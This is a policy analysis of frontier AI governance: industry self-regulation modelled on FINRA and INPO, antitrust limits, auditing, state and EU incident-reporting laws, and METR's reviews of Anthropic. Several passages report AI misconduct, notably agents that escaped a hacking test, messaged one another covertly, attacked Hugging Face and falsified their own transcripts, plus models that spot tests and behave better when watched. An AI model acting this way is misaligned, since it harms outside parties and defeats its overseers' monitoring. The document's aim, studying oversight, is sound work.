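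An Authority with its own testers would need computing power, secure premises and early access to every lab's models. That would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, as the Council on Foreign Relations warned. The same three companies would also be paying for both the rules and the testing. Accrediting outside testers looks like a better start, with the Authority running its own tests only where CAISI and the outside testers leave a gap. The British government could also help, since the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offered expertise to industry-wide work on standards without seeking to mandate anything.

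### What FINRA and INPO have that AI lacks

FINRA has power because the law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the American public to belong to it. FINRA can fine or suspend a member, and expulsion usually puts the firm out of business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals and can act on its own if FINRA does not. By contrast, an AI lab expelled from a private Authority could keep selling the same model.

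Even with all this, FINRA's predecessor, NASD, failed badly in the 1990s. Dealers on the Nasdaq market avoided certain price quotes, which kept their profit margins wide. In 1996 the SEC found that the dealers had gained undue influence over NASD, which had not policed them properly. The reforms that followed gave public members a majority on the board. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry representatives have the majority instead. FINRA made this request under federal supervision, so the founders of an unsupervised body should expect steady pressure on its independent seats.

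Copying FINRA's powers might also raise a constitutional problem, because American courts limit how far the government can hand its authority to private bodies. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, has written a paper on whether an AI equivalent would be constitutional, and its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). The Alpine ruling suggests that an order to keep a model off the market could not take effect until a government agency had reviewed it, which would delay the response to an urgent danger.

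The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the more encouraging comparison because it has no such legal powers. The US nuclear industry founded it in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO gives the grades to the companies' chief executives but not to the public. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and charges higher premiums for bad grades. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' belief that another accident anywhere would threaten them all.

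INPO also had the backing of a regulator. For years INPO warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then criticised the management again, and the company's top two executives left within months.

| | FINRA | INPO | Planned Authority |
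|---|---|---|---|
| Can a firm do business outside it? | Almost never | With difficulty, because of insurance | Yes |
| Regulator behind it | SEC | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None in the reported plan |
| Members | More than 3,000 firms | Every US operator of commercial reactors | Three founders, others undecided |
| Do members compete? | Yes | Hardly at all in its early years | Intensely |
| Basis for judging members | Detailed rules and decades of cases | Inspections by experienced operators | No settled science yet |

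Competition is the most important difference between the AI labs and the utilities in INPO. In the 1980s most utilities had local monopolies, so an operator lost nothing by showing a visitor from another company how it ran its plant, whereas OpenAI could lose a great deal by showing Anthropic how it trains a model. The labs share some of the nuclear industry's fear that a disaster at one company could bring harsh rules for all, but a lab can also win customers from a rival whose model has failed.

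Some of the missing conditions are easier to create than others. Insurers and large customers could give labs a reason to stay by insisting on membership, and a government could promise to step in if the Authority failed. The labs would still compete, so the Authority would have to guard each member's secrets from the other members as well as from outsiders.

### Which agreements antitrust law allows

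US antitrust law bans agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and European Union law contains a similar ban. American courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A good motive does not by itself make an agreement legal. In a case decided in 1978, an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe structures, and the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Labs that defended an agreement by arguing that racing is too dangerous would meet the same objection.

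| Agreement between labs | Legal risk | Ways to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Share news of a dangerous ability or a failed safeguard | Low | Leave out prices, customers and launch dates; pass sensitive details through a neutral party |
| Adopt common tests | Low to moderate | Let outsiders take part and appeal; let each lab decide how to act on the results |
| Refuse to deal with developers that fail the tests | High | Publish the results and let each company decide alone |
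| Delay a product together | Highest | Have a government order the delay, or let each lab decide alone |

In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, which is a helpful precedent for sharing safety findings. But a warning about an unreleased model can also reveal what a lab is about to launch, so a neutral party should handle the details.

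Calling a joint delay a safety measure does not protect it from antitrust law. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the equipment, partly by agreeing on when to install it. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. If three labs agreed to hold back their next models for six months, customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a court might treat the agreement as a limit on output. Anthropic's delay in November carried much less legal risk because the company decided on it alone.

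*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four ways for labs to stop work when a model shows dangerous abilities, and names antitrust law as an obstacle. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another to pause, accept a common auditor whose findings would trigger a pause for all, or pause because a law requires it. The auditor makes the arrangement more credible, but the labs would still have agreed in advance to stop together. Only the voluntary and legally required pauses avoid an agreement between rivals. A voluntary pause gives a lab little assurance that its rivals will stop, and a legally required one depends on a legislature.

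Anthropic asked regulators in 2023 for guidance on what safety coordination antitrust law permits. The Justice Department can already state in a letter whether it intends to challenge a particular plan, but the letter would not stop a state or a private company from suing. A 2004 law limits the damages a standards organisation has to pay if it has notified the government and its procedures are open and balanced. The law doesn't protect the companies taking part, and a group of three labs might not qualify. Congress could go further by creating a narrow antitrust exemption for coordination under government supervision. There is a precedent from 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to let suppliers of medical goods coordinate during the pandemic, with a defence against antitrust claims.

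Federal oversight would therefore strengthen the Authority's penalties and could also protect the labs from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, which would ordinarily be price-fixing, were immune from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC power over them. The labs lost the prospect of similar protection when the federal version stalled. Until something replaces it, the Authority should limit itself to common tests and shared findings. Hassabis's idea that the body might coordinate a slowdown would require a law, or at least an antitrust exemption.

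### The charge that incumbents would write rules against their rivals

In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them, The Straits Times reported. Other critics fear that the Authority would become a barrier to entry and exclude open-weight developers from the drafting. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating yet another organisation.

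The fear has a precedent in the fire standards that OpenAI cited as a model. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic conduit for electrical wiring in its code, which many states and cities adopt as law. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The code did not include the plastic conduit until its 1984 edition. A maker of plastic conduit sued one of the steel companies and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988.

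Hassabis had already addressed part of the charge in his plan, which exempts models below the frontier, including those of start-ups and universities, gives open-source developers a place on the board, and lets any organisation qualify as a frontier lab by building a good enough model. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, its June proposal to Congress, OpenAI also said that rules should not lock today's industry structure into law. The reported decision to leave Meta and most open-weight developers out of the first round is further evidence that the founders do not want to burden them immediately.

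These answers work better for small companies than for serious challengers. The exemption ends just when a newcomer's model becomes good enough to threaten the founders, and by then the founders will have written the tests. Giving challengers a vote before they reach the threshold would help, because they could then influence the tests. Testing also takes a larger share of a challenger's revenue. If it costs $20 million a year, a lab with revenue of $20 billion pays 0.1% of it, but a challenger with $200 million pays 10%. Fees in proportion to revenue would fix that.

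Open-weight models are a harder case, because a rule that excludes them can still be justified. Hassabis wants labs to fix critical weaknesses after release. A closed lab can do that on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. A blanket ban on open weights would benefit the founders, however, which would make their motives suspect. It would be fairer to test every model in the form an attacker could obtain, and to set the same limit for all of them on how much they may help an attacker. Testers would remove an open-weight model's safeguards before testing it, and it would pass if it still added little to what people could do without it. A closed lab's model should have to pass the same test if its weights would be easy to steal.

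## Checking that labs keep the standard

A lab can fall short of its own rules for months before anyone notices. Anthropic runs automated filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report.

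Anthropic's own staff could see every system involved but missed the problem for eleven months. Outside testers who tried the public product would have found the filters working. An auditor who listed every route to the model and asked for the filter logs on each would have had a good chance of finding the gap. The board would have learned of the gap only if someone reported it.

| Who checks | What they examine | What they can easily miss |
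|---|---|---|
| The lab's own safety team | Training, internal use, security and logs | Problems nobody thought to look for |
| Outside testers | How a model behaves | Failures in the lab's procedures; bad behaviour by a model that recognises the test |
| External auditor | Whether the lab did what its rules require | Dangers the rules leave out; evidence the lab withholds |
| Independent board committee | Reports from the others, and what managers did about them | Anything missing from those reports |

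A lab's own team is best placed to find safety incidents, but it can miss some by not searching the right records, and preparing for an outside review can help it find them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, which it had found by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some transcripts containing a fourth case, which staff came across in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

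An auditor could measure how much such a search misses. Suppose the auditor hides 100 invented break-ins among the transcripts and the lab's search finds 80 of them. If the search also finds four real ones, there were probably about five. This estimate is reliable only if the invented cases are as hard to spot as the real ones.

A safety team may also find a problem but fail to get executives to act on it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such a team needs a way to reach the board without going through the executives.

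### Testing the model from outside

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more of them and made more things up.

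Those models are long out of date, but the exercise is still a useful precedent. A rival lab knows how to test a frontier model and has a strong incentive to search thoroughly for problems, but it also has a reason to exaggerate what it finds. Few labs would give a competitor access to an unreleased model. The same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

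Tests are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given a random example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since then. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

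Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real situations. If it never recognises a test, 149 tests give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers need 748 tests for the same chance. If it recognises every test and behaves perfectly each time, testing will not catch it.

A model can also do damage by mistaking real systems for simulated ones. In all four break-ins, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems they were breaking into were real.

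Logs of real work partly solve the problem, because ordinary work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. But outside testers can read those logs only if the lab lets them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI in general. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (part of his company SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. They made four commitments for the frontier models they train and deploy:

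1. Internal controls will monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and afterwards.
2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them and make sure that problems are fixed.

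A company may choose either an auditor or an evaluator, so it could arguably keep its promise by having someone test its models without letting anyone examine its procedures.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed them:

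| Deadline | What each company must do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire a firm on 31 December, agree on a two-year programme and still be on schedule. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" for the board meeting. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing a date. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu reported that Amodei told reporters it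 was only "a start".

The minimum standards due in January are also internal to each lab, so two labs could both pass an audit without being equally careful. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, which the planned Standards Authority might eventually write.

### Who pays and accredits the auditors

The accord leaves open who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this a critical gap, because two labs could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, explain their methods and undergo quality reviews. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring it business. But she is persuasive that a firm that helped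 design a lab's controls should not be the one to approve them, and that customers can easily mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for a general endorsement.

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For about half the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within pollution limits, and the factories cut their pollution.

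An inspector can repeat a pollution reading, but a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developers is much harder to check. The labs could still copy the payment system fairly easily by paying into a fund and letting someone else choose each lab's auditor. The Standards Authority would be an awkward choice for that job because the labs would be funding the Authority, and Beth Barnes, one of its possible advisers, could end up helping to accredit METR, which she founded.

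A public body could do the accrediting instead, and two California bills would move in that direction. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards for independence, transparency and accountability. Both bills had passed the legislature and were headed to Governor Gavin Newsom when Lehane announced OpenAI's support on 9 September 2026. Lehane would have preferred a federal system with uniform rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. But a list of approved auditors does not make a lab hire one, so a state or a large customer would also have to require labs to do so.

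### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's claims about risk since 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the company's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In early 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It received a revised version of that report on 3 March and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match.

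METR has not always agreed with Anthropic. For a review of the company's February 2026 claims about automated research, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from very low to low. It made its case in part of a 186-page report, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from any remaining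 misalignment.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because limited capability becomes a weaker argument with each new model, and Anthropic had a new one the following month.

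They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR published two more assessments on 5 November, after seeing much more of Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In the public report, Anthropic had estimated that its research had sped up by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate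 just below 2 in the private version and conceded that the true figure might be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a doubling, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is probably much smaller than the error in such an estimate.

The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what they are taking on trust.

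Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned of this problem in September. She argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. If the methods are in dispute, other researchers need to see the evidence as well as the auditor's opinion of it.

One partial remedy is for the same reviewer to examine several labs at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. A reviewer with access to all four can compare them without showing any lab its rivals' secrets.

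Critics also doubt METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that the company can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Its published criticism suggests that these ties have not silenced it, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have made that criticism milder.

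According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is not fully independent operationally, since six of its staff now work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a more obvious conflict because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to train its staff on Claude and sell services based on it.

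The evaluators' lack of authority is harder to fix. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But those supervisors are backed by a government agency that can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot ask them to leave.

### How companies kept earlier promises

Before the accord, sixteen companies had already made AI promises to the White House. In 2023 and 2024, they signed up to eight voluntary commitments on matters such as outside testing and the security of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

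A company may score zero only because it kept its security arrangements private, which is sometimes sensible. The scores therefore reflect what outsiders could verify better than how the companies behaved. The lack of verifiable information is still a serious failing when rivals are deciding whether to trust one another.

A later promise was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and over the following months, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks. METR counted twelve published frameworks, so about 60% of the companies did what they promised.

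More recent disputes concern promises that a company has changed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that version 3 of Anthropic's framework had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Whoever is right, an auditor who compared Anthropic's conduct with its current policy would find no breach. A shared standard should therefore require labs to give notice before they loosen a rule, and auditors to report every change since their last visit.

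### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a lab gains 100 by breaking a rule and auditors catch it 20% of the time. Breaking the rule is profitable on average unless

0.2 × penalty > 100,

so the penalty has to exceed 500. If the lab also loses the gain when caught, anything over 400 will do, because it then keeps the 100 only in the 80% of cases that nobody notices. But it is hard to take back a lead in AI research.

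Better detection sharply lowers the penalty needed. If auditors catch half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed 200, and if they catch 80%, it must exceed 125. False accusations raise it. If auditors catch 20% of the guilty but also accuse 5% of the innocent, obeying the rule lowers a lab's chance of punishment by only 15 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed about 667. With methods as unsettled as Cotra describes, auditors are likely to both miss breaches and accuse innocent labs.

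A voluntary scheme has no fines, so other losses have to add up to the 500. One could come from lawsuits, since American law forbids companies to deceive consumers or investors, and a lab that lies about its audits could be sued. But this risk applies mainly to specific claims, so a lab's lawyers have good reason to keep its promises vague. California's SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. With a 20% chance of being caught, a single penalty of that size deters only breaches worth less than $200,000, a trivial sum for a company that spends billions on computing power.

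Another is the loss of public trust. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But that worry was about the whole industry, and a customer who distrusts every lab has little reason to switch. Insurers and large business customers have more influence because they can require an audit in a contract and end the contract if the lab fails it.

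The labs' own employees may matter most in holding labs to the standard. They are expensive to replace, and well over a thousand have signed a public statement about the pressure to race. They are also the most likely to know about a breach, so protecting those who report one makes detection more likely, and it costs much less than raising the penalty. Suppose being caught would cost a lab 150 in lost customers, departing staff and lawsuits. Auditors and insiders would then have to expose more than two-thirds of breaches to deter it. Nobody has measured what share they expose now, but one way to start would be to plant invented incidents for them to find.

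## Reporting incidents and sharing warnings

In a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026, California alleged that OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of AI agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had told the public about only 27 of them (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

Depending on the failure, a lab may have to warn other labs, notify an authority, or alert whoever can stop the model, but it doesn't always have to make a public announcement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) points out that people often confuse these tasks.

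| | Sharing warnings | Reporting an incident | Responding to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tells whom | Labs tell one another, and sometimes researchers or governments | A lab tells a designated authority | Monitors and staff alert the people who can stop the model; the lab tells anyone it has harmed |
| How fast | Continuously, ideally before any harm | Within a deadline after a defined event | At once |
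| What stays secret | Most of the content, under a confidentiality agreement | Trade secrets, and often the whole report | Flaws that attackers could use before someone fixes them |

Confusing them causes practical problems. The forum argues that labs will limit what they share if a warning to another lab also triggers a legal duty to report. If a reporting deadline assumes that the lab has finished its investigation, the report will be unreliable. An authority that receives reports also needs staff who can act on them.

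### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The forum announced on 28 March 2025 that all six of its member companies had signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past the safeguards) and poisoned training data.
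- **Threats:** attempts to steal or tamper with models, including who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve safeguards or design tests. That rule is hard to enforce for the third category. A lab that hears a rival's model can do something dangerous also learns that the ability is achievable, and its researchers can't forget it.

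*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that the forum's members had shared material ranging from collections of jailbreaks to improved safety protocols. The forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve good or harmful ends. It planned to try sharing with labs outside the forum.

The update gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings the members sent, whether every member contributed, how long a warning took to arrive, or which safeguards changed as a result. The forum could publish all of this without revealing any jailbreaks. The median time from discovery to warning would be especially useful, because under a voluntary agreement a member can delay its warning until it has fixed its own model.

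### Which incidents a lab must report

California's SB 53 has required reports of "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027, after amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to the Californian law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google adds specific deadlines.

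| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Broadly as in California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
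| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

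The New York deadline comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York penalties come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which describes the version signed in December 2025. Even the higher New York penalty is much smaller than the European one, which could reach €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

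The Californian definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has some odd gaps. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Loss of control counts as a separate category only if it kills or injures someone. So if a model escaped and stole $900 million without hurting anybody, its developer would probably not have to report the theft unless the model had also deceived the developer. All frontier developers must report, but the penalty for not reporting applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

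SB 53's rules for the first report are sensible. The form asks for the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, and the developer may amend the report later. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. The state can share them with lawmakers and other agencies, but CalMatters (2025) noted that companies may still be able to redact trade secrets. California must publish anonymised totals from January 2027. So few companies train models large enough for the law to cover that the state may have to leave out most of the useful details to keep the companies anonymous.

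### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the site's systems.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to study. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

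The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's response, so the dates of detection and notice below come from OpenAI's technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace the activity to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
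| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server, and take it offline |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI tells the maker of the server software about a flaw. The hacking tests resume the next day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
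| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents also used four accounts on four other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was under way. OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it found out and the public the next day. Containment took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the model family by 23 July, but it then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July.

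The public had to wait for basic facts. As of 24 July, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI (2026) first described the more capable of the two models involved as "pre-release", then explained a week later that it was a research prototype never intended for release. Early warnings are worth issuing even if they later need corrections like this one.

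The more serious delay came before the attack. Staff had noticed the message board in May and again in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or did not understand why it mattered. OpenAI has since set a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying behaviour. If the staff on call cannot show within another 30 minutes that a most-severe alert was a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

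OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved the monitor using lessons from this incident, so the claim is little evidence of how well it would detect a different incident.

### Testing the reporting rules on the case

California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). It injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The argument for requiring a report is stronger under the law's clause on deception. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. The test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for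 tests of deception would not obviously apply. But the state would have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

New York's law was not yet in force, and its similar definition would probably have led to the same result. The European code fits the event better because it names cyberattacks. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and this exemption probably covers the internal prototype. It is less clear whether it covers the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. Whether or not the exemption applies, the European Commission could not fine developers of such models until August 2026.

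Even if all three rules had applied, their deadlines would have made no difference. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the reports would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July in Europe and 4 August in California. OpenAI had told everyone by 21 July.

The deadlines would have mattered if they had run from 5 July, when responders found the compromised server. A 72-hour deadline would then have expired on 8 July and a five-day deadline on 10 July, both before the agents broke into Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have expired a week after the attack ended. But on 5 July OpenAI had found damage only to its own systems. That is a near miss, and none of these laws clearly requires a lab to report one.

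An outside agency might not have understood the danger either. But to write the report, someone at OpenAI would have had to ask whether agents had done anything similar before, and at least two groups of staff could have said yes.

A warning to other labs would also have been useful. OpenAI could have sent one in early July under the forum's agreement, which covers worrying autonomy, but its published timeline doesn't list one. Anthropic was also running hacking tests, and a warning might have led it to look sooner for the break-ins by its own models.

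### Anthropic's disclosures

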